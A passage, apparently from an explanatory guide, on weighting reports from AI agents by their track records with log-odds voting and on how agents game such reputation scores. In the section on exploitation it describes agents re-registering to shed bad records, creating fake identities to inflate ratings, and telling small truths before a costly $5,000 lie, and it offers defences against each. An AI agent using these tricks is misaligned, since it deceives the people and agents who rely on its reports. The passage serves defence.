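This is the same as starting every agent with one correct report and one wrong one. A new agent's estimate is 1/2, and one correct report raises it to 2/3 instead of 100 per cent. After 18 reports, all correct, the estimate is 19/20, or 95 per cent. Eighteen reports is still a short record, since an agent that is right only 85 per cent of the time has about a 5 per cent chance of getting all 18 right.

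To combine answers to a yes-or-no question, B can use likelihood ratios. An agent that is right with probability p, whichever answer is true, has a likelihood ratio of p/(1 − p). If the agents are independent, B multiplies their ratios. Adding the logarithms gives the same result, so each agent's vote should have the weight

log(p / (1 − p)).

Suppose A is 95 per cent accurate and says that the vase was broken, while C and D, each 70 per cent accurate, say that it was intact. With natural logarithms, A's weight is log(19) = 2.94. C and D have 0.85 each, or 1.69 together, so A outweighs them. If B had no view beforehand, the chance that A is right is about 78 per cent. A would also outweigh three agents who were each 70 per cent accurate, but not four.

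An agent that is right 50 per cent of the time has a weight of zero, so under this rule newcomers don't affect the result. An agent that is usually wrong has a negative weight, so its "yes" counts as a "no". B should reverse an agent's answers in this way only if that agent's record is long.

When there are more than two possible answers, agreement between C and D counts for more, because two agents who err independently will often choose different wrong answers. If they spread their errors evenly across the wrong answers and all the answers start out equally likely, A's answer is still slightly more probable than theirs with four options, but less probable with five. Kim and colleagues' findings suggest that real models don't spread their errors evenly, so B shouldn't give agreement this extra weight without checking how often C and D have made the same mistake.

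### How agents can exploit a score

An agent with a bad record can abandon its name and register again as a new agent. If it has made two correct reports and eight wrong ones, its score is 3/12, or 25 per cent, and registering again returns it to 50 per cent. Giving newcomers no weight removes the benefit of a single new name. That rule doesn't help if B accepts ratings from strangers, because A's operator could create 18 new identities that each report one correct claim by A, raising A's score to 95 per cent in minutes.

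An agent can also earn a good score with small true claims before telling a large lie. Suppose A makes 98 true claims about refunds of $5 and then a false one about a refund of $5,000. Its score falls only from 99 to 98 per cent, although the lie cost about ten times as much as all the honest refunds together. B can keep separate records for large and small claims and check every large claim regardless of A's score. Weng and colleagues found that language models followed a wrong group more often after it had been right several times, which suggests that they are vulnerable to this trick.

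An operator may also replace the model behind a name. The old record then describes a program that is no longer running, even if nobody intended to deceive B. If A attests to a hash of its program, B can attach the record to that hash instead of the name and start a new record when the hash changes.

A public registry could let B use other agents' experience of A. ERC-8004, a standard for such registries on the Ethereum blockchain, lets agents register an identity, collect feedback and support their claims with validation from others. *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (2026) examined its use in practice and concluded that B couldn't rely on the resulting reputations. Many identities were placeholders, and much of the feedback was coordinated. Ratings were also cheap to manipulate and hard to compare, because the standard doesn't define what a rating means, what evidence it needs or how to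 combine it with others. *Agent-to-Agent Finance* (2026), a review of payment systems for agents, cites a separate study that found many registrations but little use, and better evidence mostly for a few agents.

A registry could require each rating to point to a real payment, which anyone can verify on the blockchain. That would make fake ratings more expensive, but only by the transaction fees if A's operator is paying its own accounts. B can avoid the problem by counting only ratings from agents whose reports it has checked, though it will have far fewer ratings.
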